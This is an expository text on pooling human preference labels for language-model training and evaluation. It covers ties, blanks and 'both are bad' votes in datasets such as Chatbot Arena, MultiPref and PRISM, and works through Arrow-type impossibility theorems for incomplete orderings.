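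A design that asks about several criteria separately comes closer to capturing incomparability. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a project on public space in which participants compared pairs of images on three criteria chosen at random from six, using a slider from −1 to 1 for each. A participant could favour the left image on one criterion and the right on another without giving an overall verdict. Averaging the sliders would lose this information, since −0.8 and 0.8 average to zero, as do two neutral answers. Participants had to answer on at least one criterion, and the researchers showed only three at a time because showing all six caused fatigue. Half the criteria are therefore blank in every comparison for a reason unrelated to anyone's preferences.

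### Disliking both responses

Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, lets raters choose either answer, a tie or "both are bad". Raters choose a tie by comparing the answers with each other, but they choose "both are bad" by comparing them with a standard they have in mind. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) models "both are bad" as the choice of someone who finds neither answer acceptable. That person may well prefer one answer to the other.

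Their data support this reading. They studied about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. "Both are bad" made up 17.1% of the votes on average and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share of ties didn't change, so the increase came from votes that would once have picked a winner. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the remaining decisive votes showed no trend. When the same people judged the same pair of models, "both are bad" votes also rose, by 2.3 points a month, so a change in who was voting can't explain the whole rise.

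People's standards seem to have risen while their ability to say which answer was better stayed about the same. If so, many "both are bad" votes hide a preference that the same rater would have reported a year earlier. Recording such votes as indifference would be a mistake, and a growing one, because their share on unchanged models kept rising. We can't tell from the votes what any one person would have chosen without that button, since almost every vote concerns a new prompt.

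### How many people judge a pair

In model evaluation data, nearly all comparisons can have a single rater. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, grouped Arena votes by prompt and model pair, using only model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes. More than 99.9% of the groups contained one vote, and only one group contained two. Two models can therefore be compared hundreds of times with only one person judging each pair of responses.

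Training datasets vary more, and some can't be used to compare how different raters judged the same item. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked for datasets in which different kinds of raters had judged the same items. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models and their scores for the responses, each conversation has one participant, so no two people rate the same item. HelpSteer2, a predecessor of NVIDIA's dataset, contains scores for individual responses but no record of who gave them.

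In MultiPref, two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair, which gives some idea of what the missing raters might have answered. The two experts gave different labels 50.1% of the time. On 2,885 pairs, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, but the two groups still gave different labels for 23.6% of these pairs. They picked opposite winners for 9.2%, and for the other 14.4% one group called a tie while the other preferred one of the responses. So when only one person has judged a pair, we can't safely assume that a second person would have agreed, or even had a preference.

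How the analyst treats split groups also matters a great deal. When Jha counted every split as a tie, the experts and crowdworkers picked opposite winners on 2.5% of all MultiPref pairs. With the same people and answers, the figure was 29.8% under a rule that resolved splits in favour of the first response, then the second, and only then a tie.

### Where ties occur

If ties usually meant that two responses were equally good, we would expect more ties between evenly matched models, and Lee found this pattern. The median tie rate was 11.4% across Arena's well-sampled model pairs and 21.1% among near-even pairs, where the decisive votes split 60 to 40 or closer. Across all the pairs, the tie rate fell as the winning margin grew, with a correlation of −0.575.

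Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. In 106,000 votes from the same platform, the chance of a draw had little to do with how close the two models' ratings were and more to do with the prompt. Draws were 37% more likely on prompts that an AI model had rated as very easy, and 35% more likely on those it had rated as highly objective. This may be because any competent model gives much the same answer to a question like "What is the capital of France?"

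The results may conflict partly because Tang and colleagues compared the models' overall ratings, while Lee used the actual split of votes between two particular models. Draws were also 30–40% of the votes in Tang and colleagues' three datasets, far above Lee's tie rate. Their analysis has only three outcomes although Arena has four buttons, so their draws may include "both are bad" votes, which we would not expect to depend on how close the models are. Neither result is about how close two particular responses are, since two models can each win half the time even if one response is much better on every prompt.

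What a blank means can also depend on the rater's habits. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements, reports that some raters never called a tie, while one did so in 25.7% of comparisons. Raters who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. The study suggests that they may have been missing real differences, but they could also have been more candid about having no preference.

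Ties have several causes, so no way of coding them is obviously correct, and the choice affects the results. Suppose 60 people choose model A, 40 choose model B and 25 call a tie. The table shows A's share under the three codings that Lee compared, followed by two of Lee's results. The first is the 10th-percentile margin. A margin is the distance between a model's share of the votes and one half, and a tenth of the Arena model pairs have a margin below this value. The second is the number of judgements needed for a 90% chance of detecting a margin that large.

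| How ties count | A's share in the example | 10th-percentile margin | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 60% | 0.133 | 186 |
| Half a vote for each model | 58% | 0.105 | 300 |
| As a loss for the model listed first | 48% | 0.093 | 385 |

The last coding makes B the winner when A is listed first. Lee intended it as a worst case, and nobody would want to train on it, but it bounds how much the ties could matter. Dropping ties gives the largest margins and makes people's preferences look more decisive than they were. But Tang and colleagues found that rating systems predicted Arena votes slightly better when they ignored draws, a relative gain of 1–3%, even though the votes to predict included draws. They describe Arena's own method as counting a draw as both a win and a loss, which pulls the two ratings together. If the draw happened because the prompt was easy, there was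 no reason to move the ratings.

A developer can avoid some of this by keeping more than one number for each pair. Camps, Mora and Saumell (2009), in *A Continuous Rating Method for Preferential Voting. The Incomplete Case*, record both the margin between two options and the turnout, meaning the share of voters who expressed a view about them. They count a tie as half a vote each way and a missing comparison as no vote. If 100 people call a tie, the margin is zero and the turnout is 100%. If 20 prefer a, 20 prefer b and 60 leave the pair blank, the margin is still zero but the turnout is 40%. Camps and colleagues also mention treating all the options a voter left off a list as equally good, but object that the voter may not have meant that. Turnout can't separate the causes of a blank, though, because a voter who found the options incomparable lowers it by the same amount as one who never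 saw them.

### Labels where there is no settled preference

People often answer questions on which they have no view, so a dataset without blanks isn't necessarily more complete. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes and have studied them since 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related. Later researchers found that the pattern of answers can change dramatically once a survey offers "I don't know". In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that RLHF has neglected the problem of non-attitudes.

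Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of scores in PRISM where one person had rated nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, response and model were identical. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

They classed 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 (32%) as preferences constructed on the spot. In one of those 14, a rater scored a neutral answer to the question "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and then at 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the score may have depended on which quality the rater noticed first. Incomparability probably often looks like this when the interface requires an answer. A rater who can't weigh two qualities against each other scores by whichever one is on their mind, and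 the data show a definite preference that might have been the reverse an hour later.

The 57% is the share of non-attitudes among the 44 cases where scores had already differed by 15 points or more, not among all labels. The classification also depended partly on content. A wildly varying score for a greeting counted as a non-attitude because people have little to prefer in a greeting, so it's unsurprising that all the inconsistencies on generic content fell into that class. PRISM's scores also aren't pairwise choices, and someone who scores everything 20 points lower on a bad day still ranks the responses in the same order. The study is good evidence that some labels have no settled preference behind them, but not of how many pairwise labels would flip.

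Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that such labels are random and average out. In PluriHarms, a dataset where people rate how harmful prompts are, the more inconsistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the rest, and removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale could explain part of this, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, these differences mean the errors won't necessarily cancel.

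Forcing raters to choose when they have no preference can break unanimity or create a false appearance of it. If everyone else prefers a to b, one rater who has no preference and picks at random will break the agreement half the time. If three raters have no preference and all pick at random, they will agree a quarter of the time. If something steers them the same way, such as an instruction to prefer the shorter response, they may agree every time.

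Most preference datasets can't show how often any of this happens, because raters rarely answer the same question twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items, which would add little to the cost of labelling. This check would identify some unstable answers, though it would miss a rater who consistently follows a tie-breaking instruction.

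## Arrow's theorem when orderings may be incomplete

If the pooled ranking may leave pairs unranked, a rule can meet full unanimity and independence without a dictator, but any such rule gives some raters a veto. If raters may leave pairs blank but the pooled ranking must rank every pair, no rule can meet both conditions, not even a dictatorial one. In both theorems, a blank means incomparability.

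### The Pareto rule

The Pareto rule ranks a above b if every rater strictly prefers a to b, and otherwise leaves the pair unranked. The result is always transitive, because raters who all rank a above b and b above c must also rank a above c. The rule meets full unanimity by definition, and it meets independence because its ranking of a pair depends only on how raters compare that pair. Pini and colleagues use it to show that these two conditions don't require a dictator when orderings may be incomplete. No rater can force a above b, since any other rater can block that ranking by preferring b or by leaving the pair blank.

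However, the rule ranks very few pairs. Suppose each rater answers any given pair with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Ten raters all answer a pair 10.7% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power), and fifty raters all answer about 0.001% of the time.

The raters who answer must also agree. If each rater independently picks the more popular of two responses with the same probability, InstructGPT's agreement rate of about 73% implies that this probability is about 84%. When ten such raters all answer, they will all agree on about 17% of pairs. With the blanks included, the Pareto rule ranks about 1.9% of pairs for ten raters and almost none for fifty. It would rank even fewer on InstructGPT's own data, because most comparisons had only one label.

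Although the rule has no dictator, every rater has a great deal of power over it. Pini and colleagues distinguish three grades of dictator to describe this:

| Grade | What the rater controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong dictator | The pooled ranking always copies the rater's ordering, including its ties and gaps | A rule that returns rater 1's ordering |
| Dictator | The pooled ranking always follows the rater's strict preferences | A rule that follows rater 1, and turns to rater 2 where rater 1 is indifferent |
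| Weak dictator | The pooled ranking never reverses the rater's strict preferences or turns them into ties, but may leave the pair unranked | Any rater under the Pareto rule |

A rule can have at most one dictator but any number of weak dictators. For example, a rule that never ranks anything never contradicts anyone, so every rater is a weak dictator. A weak dictator may therefore have no more influence than anyone else, as with rules that pick winners.

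### Oligarchies

Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, showed that there is little room for a rule that ranks more pairs than the Pareto rule and still has no dictator. He kept Arrow's other conditions, including complete individual orderings, but let the pooled ranking leave pairs unranked. With three or more options and a finite number of raters, every such rule has exactly one oligarchy. If all its members strictly prefer a to b, the pooled ranking puts a above b. If even one member strictly prefers a to b, the pooled ranking can't put b above a or tie them. A pair therefore stays unranked when two members have opposite strict preferences over it.

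As in Arrow's proof, the group of all raters is decisive, so there is a smallest decisive group, G. Suppose some members of G rank a above b, yet the pooled ranking puts b at least as high as a. Add a third option, c, without changing how anyone relates a and b. The members of G who rank a above b place c between the two, the other members place c below both, and everyone outside G places c above both.

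Everyone in G ranks a above c, so the pooled ranking does too, and by transitivity it also ranks b above c. But only the members of G who don't prefer a to b rank b above c. Their ranking prevails over everyone else's, so they form a decisive group smaller than G, which contradicts the choice of G.

Unlike in Arrow's proof, the decisive group can stop shrinking at any size, because the pooled ranking can leave a pair unranked when the group's members disagree on it. Weymark describes the result as a trade-off between sharing power widely and ranking as many pairs as possible. With the agreement rate from the InstructGPT example and no blanks, an oligarchy of two raters would rank 73% of pairs, one of three about 60%, and one of ten about 17%. An oligarchy of one is Arrow's dictator, and it ranks every pair on which its member has a strict preference.

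A developer who wants to treat all raters alike has to put all of them in the oligarchy. Weymark proved that only one rule treats all raters alike and also meets a stronger unanimity condition, under which a goes above b if every rater finds a at least as good and at least one strictly prefers it. That rule, called the strong Pareto rule, puts a at least as high as b exactly when every rater does. It differs from the Pareto rule only when some raters are indifferent. If nine raters prefer a to b and the tenth finds them equally good, the strong Pareto rule ranks a above b and the Pareto rule leaves them unranked.

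Gibbard proved a similar theorem in 1969 for pooled rankings that compare every pair but allow intransitive ties. In that setting, a disagreement within the oligarchy produces a tie instead of leaving the pair unranked. A reward model's scores can't represent intransitive ties, because tied scores are equal and equality is transitive.

Fishburn's (1974) *Impossibility Theorems without the Social Completeness Axiom* had already relaxed completeness and still obtained an Arrow-type impossibility. As Weymark explains, Fishburn fixed in advance which pairs the rule must rank, whereas in Weymark's theorem the unranked pairs can change with the raters' preferences. Letting a rule skip certain pairs is therefore not enough to avoid dictatorship, because it matters whether the rule can skip the pairs that people disagree about.

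### When an oligarch leaves a pair blank

Weymark's raters rank everything. Endriss and Grandi (2016), in *Graph Aggregation*, cover raters whose own orderings are incomplete. They call a rule Arrovian if it meets three conditions:

- Unanimity: if every rater finds a at least as good as b, the pooled ranking puts a at least as high as b.
- Groundedness: if no rater finds a at least as good as b, the pooled ranking doesn't put a at least as high as b.
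- Independence of irrelevant edges: whether the pooled ranking puts a at least as high as b depends only on which raters find a at least as good as b.

Unanimity and groundedness together imply full unanimity. They call a rule oligarchic if it puts a at least as high as b exactly when every member of some fixed group does. Their Theorem 26 concerns a rule F that takes and returns possibly incomplete orderings of three or more options: "Then F is Arrovian if and only if it is oligarchic." If the group has one member, the rule copies that member's ordering, including any gaps. If the group contains everyone, the rule is the strong Pareto rule.

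This description is so simple partly because the independence condition is stronger than Arrow's. Arrow's condition lets a rule consider how raters relate a to b in both directions, so the rule can distinguish a rater who prefers a from one who is indifferent. *Arrovian Juntas* (Eisermann, 2018) classifies the rules that meet Arrow's condition and finds more variety. In one example, raters 1 and 2 settle a pair if they agree. If rater 2 is indifferent, rater 1 decides alone, but if rater 1 is indifferent, raters 2 and 3 have to agree. Rater 3 therefore has some influence without being in the oligarchy. However, these hierarchies apply only when an oligarch is indifferent, and they don't remove anyone's veto.

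Eisermann also proved that an oligarch can veto the ranking of a pair by leaving it blank. Suppose the pooled ranking puts a above b although one oligarch finds them incomparable. Under Eisermann's conditions, a rule has to treat all pairs alike, so if everyone relates b to c as they relate a to b, the pooled ranking also puts b above c, and therefore a above c. But that oligarch, who can't compare b with either a or c, may still rank c above a. The pooled ranking would then reverse an oligarch's strict preference, which it can't do.

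Such a veto might be reasonable when a rater refuses to rank the kind response against the accurate one. But most blanks in preference data probably come from raters who never saw the pair, so a developer who applied an oligarchic rule to raw labels would mostly be treating missing data as vetoes.

Letting raters have incomplete orderings doesn't allow better rules either. Eisermann showed that every rule meeting his conditions for complete individual orderings extends to incomplete ones in exactly one way. If raters must be treated alike, the only rules left are the strong Pareto rule and one that makes everything tied regardless of the labels.

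### When the pooled ranking has no gaps

A reward model ranks every pair of responses, so it corresponds to a rule that may receive incomplete orderings but must return a complete one. When there are three or more responses and raters may submit any incomplete ordering, no such rule satisfies both full unanimity and independence. This is true even with one rater, whose preferences are all unanimous by definition.

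Independence requires the pooled ranking of a pair to be the same whenever all raters leave that pair blank, so each pair has a fixed default. Suppose a developer uses alphabetical order as the default, which puts a above b and b above c. If the only rater ranks c above a and leaves the other two pairs blank, full unanimity puts c above a, which forms a cycle with the defaults.

Choosing a different default doesn't help, and neither does treating blank pairs as ties. Suppose the default ranks a at least as high as b, and take any third response c.

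1. Let every rater rank b above c and leave the other pairs blank. The pooled ranking has a at least as high as b and b above c, so it puts a above c. Everyone left a and c blank, so the default for that pair must be a above c.
2. Let every rater rank c above a and leave the other pairs blank. The pooled ranking has c above a and a at least as high as b, so it puts c above b. The default for b and c must therefore be c above b.
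3. Let every rater rank b above a and leave the other pairs blank. The two defaults put a above c and c above b, so the pooled ranking puts a above b. Full unanimity requires the opposite.

If every rater leaves a pair blank, the pooled ranking must therefore leave it unranked too, so the pooled ranking can't be complete. This argument holds for any number of raters and doesn't involve dictators. In Arrow's setting, a developer can always meet full unanimity and independence by copying one rater's ordering. Here the copied ordering may have gaps, so copying doesn't guarantee a complete ranking.

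Gaps cause this problem, but ties don't. If a dictator ranks everything but has some ties, the developer can break them alphabetically and still get a transitive ranking, because tied responses form groups that can be ordered internally without disturbing the rest. Incomparable responses need not form such groups, as the small-improvement example showed, so filling gaps with fixed defaults can contradict the rater's other preferences.

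Filling one rater's gaps with another's preferences can fail for the same reason. Suppose rater 1 ranks c above a and leaves the other comparisons blank, while rater 2 ranks a above b above c. A rule that follows rater 1 where possible and rater 2 elsewhere produces a cycle, with c above a, a above b and b above c. If rater 1 has ties instead of gaps, the same procedure produces a consistent ordering, and it appears as the second example in the table of dictators.

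The closest published result seems to be Eisermann's. His classification implies that if a rule respects unanimous strict preferences, it leaves unranked any pair on which all the oligarchs are silent, so it can't always return a complete ranking. He also assumes that the pooled ranking puts a at least as high as b whenever everyone finds a at least as good, whereas the three steps above need only full unanimity. Under Endriss and Grandi's conditions, the conclusion is immediate because groundedness requires the pooled ranking to leave a pair unranked if everyone does.

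A developer who needs a complete ranking will probably give up independence. Any incomplete ordering of a finite set of responses can be extended to a complete one, so a rule can always respect a single rater's preferences and fill in the rest. In the alphabetical example, it could return c, a, b. This violates independence, because a label on a different pair reverses the default order of b and c, but it contradicts no rater's label. Independence is harder to defend for a pair that nobody has ranked than for one that everyone has, because labels on other pairs are the only evidence about an unranked pair.

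### What the theorem on restricted orderings covers

Pini and colleagues' main theorem on pooled rankings, their Theorem 5, seems at first to apply to much of this case. Raters may have any incomplete orderings, but the pooled ranking must be "restricted", meaning that either the options with nothing above them are all tied with one another or the options with nothing below them are. The pooled ranking may have gaps elsewhere. With at least two raters and three options, every such rule that satisfies full unanimity and independence has a weak dictator.

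The three-step argument shows that no rule of this kind can satisfy both full unanimity and independence. If every rater leaves every pair blank, the pooled ranking must leave every pair unranked. Each option then has nothing above or below it, and no two options are tied, so the ranking isn't restricted. The theorem is true, but it gives no information about weak dictators on this domain because no rule satisfies its conditions.

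Pini and colleagues derive seven impossibility results, which differ in the orderings that raters may have and those that the rule may return. The two that allow every incomplete ordering as an input are vacuous in this way. The other five require raters to have complete orderings. These results are not vacuous, because copying one rater's ordering produces an acceptable ranking when that ordering has to meet the same requirements as the output.

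Complete individual orderings also strengthen the conclusion from a weak dictator to a dictator. Weymark's theorem implies that the rule has an oligarchy. If the oligarchy had two members, they could submit exactly opposite rankings, and the pooled ranking would then leave every pair unranked and so wouldn't be restricted. The oligarchy therefore has only one member. Endriss and Grandi reach a similar conclusion for incomplete orderings by requiring the raters' orderings to be restricted as well as the pooled one. Under their three conditions, the rule must copy one rater. Endriss and Grandi note that Pini and colleagues allow a wider range of inputs, which makes an impossibility more likely. An impossibility is certain when every incomplete ordering is allowed.

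Endriss and Grandi also discuss a theorem that Doyle and Wellman published in 1991, which relaxes the requirement of a complete ranking in a way that suits preference data better. A rule is conflict-resolving if it ranks every pair that at least one rater has ranked, though not necessarily in that rater's order. It can leave other pairs unranked. In Endriss and Grandi's version, any Arrovian rule with this property is a dictatorship.

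But a dictatorship isn't conflict-resolving if there are two or more raters and any of them may leave blanks. When the dictator leaves a pair blank and someone else ranks it, copying the dictator leaves the pair unranked. So no Arrovian rule is conflict-resolving on this domain either. A developer can't avoid the problem by ranking only the pairs that someone labeled.

These results may matter less in practice than they appear to. Full unanimity applies only when every rater has answered a pair. If a developer shows each pair to only one of 40 contractors, that never happens, so even a useless ranking that was fixed before any labeling and ignores all the labels would satisfy the condition. To rule out such a ranking on sparse data, a unanimity condition has to count only the raters who answered.

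### Majority rule with gaps

Pini and colleagues also found circumstances in which majority rule works without weak dictators. They assume that raters have no ties. Their version ranks a above b if more than half of all raters prefer a, where the total includes raters who find the two incomparable. If neither response has such a majority, the pair stays unranked.

The rule ranks far more pairs than the Pareto rule. If raters answer with probability 0.8 and pick the more popular response 84% of the time, as before, the rule ranks about 80% of pairs with ten raters and about 99% with fifty. But a blank still counts against both responses. In MultiPref, only four of 227 raters judged each pair, so no response could come close to a majority of all raters.

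Majority rule can also fail to be transitive in a way that doesn't arise with complete orderings. Suppose one rater ranks a above b above c, another ranks only a above b, and a third ranks only b above c. Two of the three put a above b and two put b above c, but only one puts a above c, which is short of a majority. The result leaves a and c unranked, so it isn't transitive, even though it contains no cycle.

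One condition that prevents this is a version of Amartya Sen's value restriction. Among any three responses, there must be one that no rater ranks first, one that no rater ranks second, or one that no rater ranks third. This must hold for every way of completing the raters' orderings. The condition fails in the example because the second rater's ordering could become c, a, b and the third's could become b, c, a. Together with the first rater's a, b, c, these make the Condorcet cycle, in which every response appears in every place.

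The condition is most plausible when raters leave few blanks and rank responses similarly. A single rater who can't compare any of three responses could have any of the six strict orderings of them, which makes the condition harder to meet. More blanks weaken the guarantee, even if the raters who left them would have agreed with everyone else.

The other condition is for raters who rank very little. If no rater ranks three responses in a row, such as a above b above c, majority rule can't do so either. A majority for a over b and a majority for b over c each contain more than half of the raters, so they share at least one rater, who would have to rank all three in a row. Pini and colleagues also require all the raters' orderings to have one of two shapes, with either one response above two incomparable ones or one below them, but this argument doesn't need that requirement.

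InstructGPT's contractors would violate this condition on almost every prompt, since they ranked between four and nine responses. A dataset with only two responses per prompt meets it automatically if one treats each prompt separately, but Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to two responses, so the condition isn't needed there.

### Vetoes and a weaker form of independence

An oligarchy is less extreme than a dictatorship because each member can block a ranking but can't impose one. Still, the people who proved these theorems don't recommend the resulting rules. Endriss and Grandi call oligarchies "decidedly unattractive", and Eisermann objects that under the strong Pareto rule "a single deviant voter can annihilate this over-ambitious consensus". He also points out that a small oligarchy excludes most people and a large one often reaches no conclusion.

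A veto can also let one rater determine how a chatbot behaves. The chatbot has to answer even when the raters have not ranked its possible answers. If the developer leaves the starting model's behaviour unchanged in those cases, a rater who likes that behaviour can preserve it against everyone else by vetoing the alternatives, but a rater who dislikes it cannot use a veto to change it.

Holliday and Kelley (2022), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, accept that giving every voter a veto may suit a small committee that values unanimity, but consider it impractical where people are bound to disagree. They argue that the problem is independence, and that giving up transitivity helps little unless independence is changed too. They cite a 1977 theorem by Julian Blau and Rajat Deb on rules that must avoid cycles but need not be transitive. If such a rule meets independence, treats all options alike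 and never penalises an option for gaining support, then some voter has a veto whenever there are at least as many options as voters.

In their alternative, the advantage-standard model, the rule ranks a above b if the advantage of a over b exceeds a standard. The advantage depends only on how voters rank those two options, as independence requires, but the standard may depend on everything else in the profile. Independence is the special case in which the standard never changes.

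One rule that fits the model uses an idea from game theory called covering. It ranks a above b if a beats b in a majority vote and every option that beats a also beats b. The advantage is a's margin of victory over b. The standard is zero if every option that beats a also beats b, and otherwise it equals the number of voters, which no margin can exceed. Holliday and Kelley compare two profiles like these:

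| Rater | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| 2 | b, a, c | b, c, a |
| 3 | a, b, c | c, a, b |

Each rater relates a and b the same way in both profiles, and a beats b by one vote. In the first profile nothing beats a, so the standard is zero and the rule ranks a above b. In the second, c beats a but does not beat b, so the standard is three and the rule leaves a and b unranked. Independence would require the same result in both. But the second profile is the Condorcet cycle, which gives no basis for ranking any response above another if the rule treats all raters and responses alike.

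The covering rule is transitive, respects unanimity, treats all voters alike and gives nobody a veto. It also satisfies a weaker form of independence. Changing how voters rank other options can remove the ranking of a above b, as in the table, but cannot reverse it, because the rule never ranks an option above one that beats it in a majority vote.

Holliday and Kelley assume that every voter has a complete ordering, so their results don't directly apply when raters leave blanks. But the rule's strict rankings are still transitive, however many blanks there are, if each pair's margin counts only the raters who ranked that pair. If a covers b and b covers c, then a beats b, and everything that beats b also beats c, so a beats c. Anything that beats a also beats b, and therefore c, so a covers c.

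Full unanimity also holds. If everyone ranks a above b, a rater who ranks another response d above a must also rank d above b, and a rater who ranks b above d must also rank a above d. So d's margin over b is at least as large as its margin over a, and a covers b. Of the two arguments, only this one needs each rater's ordering to be transitive, so a developer would first have to add the preferences that a rater's labels imply.

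For the three raters whose majority preferences were not transitive, the covering rule gives the full ranking a, b, c. Only the first rater compared a with c, and that one preference is enough for a to beat c. Blanks no longer act as vetoes, but a single label can decide a pair. That may be a weak basis for a ranking when two experts disagree as often as they did in MultiPref.

The covering rule still leaves many pairs unranked. It ranks none of the three pairs if a beats b by five votes, b beats c by three, and c beats a by one. Holliday and Kelley discuss two other rules, Ranked Pairs and Split Cycle, that discard the weakest majority preference, here c over a, and keep a above b and b above c. Nobody has a veto under these rules either, but their rankings are not always transitive. In this example they leave a and c unranked, because ranking a above c would overrule the majority that prefers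 c.

Arrow defended completeness by arguing that society has to choose something. Holliday and Kelley reply that one can choose from an incomplete ranking by taking any option that has nothing ranked above it, and a transitive ranking of finitely many options always has at least one. Dividing the options into two groups, choosing from each in this way, and then choosing among those that remain also gives the same result as choosing from all of them at once, a property Arrow wanted. They add that it can be useful to know whether two remaining options are tied or incomparable, since a tie might call for a coin toss and incomparability for more discussion.

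This works for a developer who only has to pick one response to show a user, but not for one who needs a score for every response. Holliday and Kelley cite a theorem by Nick Baigent about rules that combine complete individual orderings into a complete, transitive ranking and satisfy full unanimity and the weaker form of independence. With at least four options, every such rule has a voter whose strict preferences it never reverses, though it may turn them into ties. To avoid giving anyone that power, a rule that returns a complete ranking and keeps full unanimity has to violate even the weaker form of independence, so changes in how people rank other responses can sometimes reverse the order of a and b.

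## Agreement among those who answered

Full unanimity does not apply to a comparison that even one rater leaves blank, so a developer might consider only the raters who answered. Respondent unanimity requires the pooled ranking to put a above b if at least one rater ranks a above b and none ranks b above a.

Some institutions already count votes this way. A decision that needs unanimity in the Council of the European Union, such as one on taxation, passes if everyone who doesn't abstain votes for it, as Terzopoulou explains in *Quota Rules for Incomplete Judgments* (2020). *Trust Brokerage Systems for the Internet* defines a "unanimity" as a pair with some votes in one direction and none in the other. But a rater who never saw a pair hasn't knowingly let the others decide, as a minister who abstains has.

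### Three labels that no ranking can respect

Suppose three raters each label one pair. Rater 1 ranks a above b, rater 2 ranks b above c, and rater 3 ranks c above a. Nobody disagrees about any pair, so respondent unanimity requires the pooled ranking to put a above b, b above c and c above a. No transitive ranking can do this. So with at least three raters and three responses, no pooling rule that returns a transitive ranking can satisfy respondent unanimity for every profile of incomplete orderings.

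This impossibility doesn't depend on independence, so a rule that considers all the labels at once can't avoid it. Allowing gaps in the pooled ranking doesn't help either, because respondent unanimity requires the rule to rank all three pairs. The covering rule that Holliday and Kelley discuss satisfies full unanimity but not respondent unanimity, because it leaves all three pairs unranked here.

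Adding the preferences that each rater's labels imply changes nothing, since a single label implies no others. With four responses, two raters can create the problem. Suppose rater 1 ranks a above b and c above d, while rater 2 ranks b above c and d above a. Both orderings are transitive and the raters never contradict each other, but their combined labels form a cycle, with a above b, b above c, c above d, and d above a.

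Such cycles could be fairly common. Suppose three different raters label the three pairs among a, b and c, and each label independently follows the popular order a, b, c with probability p. The labels form a cycle if the label on a and c is the only one that goes against the popular order, or the only one that follows it. The total probability is p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p), which is half the rate at which two raters disagree. InstructGPT's agreement rate of about 73% would give a cycle in about 13.5% of such triples. Five responses contain ten triples, so if a different rater labeled every pair, a prompt would have more than one cycle on average. This didn't happen for a typical InstructGPT prompt because one contractor ranked all its responses.

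Terzopoulou gives an example that doesn't involve preference rankings. A college board must decide whether to buy from farm A, whether to buy from farm B, and whether to offer fresh fruit, which only these farms can supply. Eighty percent of the members oppose farm B and have no view on the other questions. The other 20% oppose farm A, support farm B and want the fruit. Those with a view on farm A or on fruit are therefore unanimous, though they make up only a fifth of the board, and a large majority rejects farm B. If the board follows these views, it must offer fruit without buying from either farm.

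### Why real ties don't cause a cycle

When orderings are complete, a rater who doesn't rank b above a must find a at least as good as b. Respondent unanimity is then the same as strong Pareto, Weymark's stronger unanimity condition, which allows some raters to be indifferent. Strong Pareto never produces a cycle from complete orderings.

To see why, suppose rater 1 ranks a above b and also has to rank c. To preserve the agreement that b is above c, rater 1 must find b at least as good as c. But then rater 1 ranks a above c, which breaks the agreement that c is above a. Rater 1 can't avoid this by ranking c equal to both a and b, because indifference is transitive and would make a and b equal too.

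Coding blanks as ties brings the cycle back. The file then records that rater 1 prefers a to b, finds b and c equally good, and finds a and c equally good. No ordering contains all three judgements, and the other two raters' entries have the same fault. If a developer applies strong Pareto to each pair, the result is again a above b, b above c and c above a. A developer who checked only for missing entries would find none, because each rater's two blanks have been replaced with ties the rater never reported.

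*Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences*, by Heitzig, proposes a weaker condition for rules that pick winners. If everyone with a view on a and b prefers a, then b can't win unless a chain of similar agreements leads from b back to a. In the three-label example, each response has such a chain, so the condition excludes none of them. A rule can always satisfy this condition, but the condition doesn't help choose among responses when the agreements between them form a cycle.

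The rating method of Camps and colleagues also rates the three responses equally, but its ratings reflect how many comparisons the raters left blank. With three options, ratings range from 1 (best) to 3 (worst). In the three-label example, with three voters in total, each response gets 2.67. If the raters instead submit the complete orderings of the Condorcet cycle, each gets 2. A Bradley–Terry fit would give three equal scores in both cases, so its scores would not distinguish them.

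### When one rater settles a pair

If only one rater answers a pair, respondent unanimity makes that rater's preference the pooled preference. Amartya Sen's liberal paradox of 1970 has a similar structure. It concerns rules that give at least two people each the final say over some pair of options, as people might have over their private lives. No such rule can both respect full unanimity and avoid cycles for every profile.

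Sen's example involves a prude, a libertine and one copy of a racy novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each has the final say over his own reading, "nobody reads it" ranks above "the prude reads it", and "the libertine reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". Both prefer the prude to read it rather than the libertine, which completes a cycle.

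One of the three links in Sen's cycle comes from full unanimity. In the three-label example, each link comes from a single rater, so the cycle needs no preference that everyone shares. Sen's prude also has the final say about his own reading even if everyone else objects, whereas Rater 1 decides between a and b only because nobody else answered, and would lose that power if one other rater labeled b over a.

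Respondent unanimity doesn't make anyone a dictator, because a dictator's preferences prevail on every pair, however many people disagree. When two raters disagree about a pair, respondent unanimity lets the rule side with either of them. But the condition does create a great deal of power over individual pairs, which the developer distributes when assigning the work. An InstructGPT contractor who alone ranked the responses to a prompt had that power over every pair of those responses.

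Whether one person should settle a pair depends on why the others left it blank. Heitzig points out that people may say they are undecided because they want to leave the decision to those who know more or have a greater interest in the outcome. In that case, following the one rater who answered respects the others' wishes. But Heitzig objects to letting one person decide when the others have called a tie. If all but one member of a fairly large jury find two candidates equally good, he would rather choose between them at random than exclude one on a single juror's preference.

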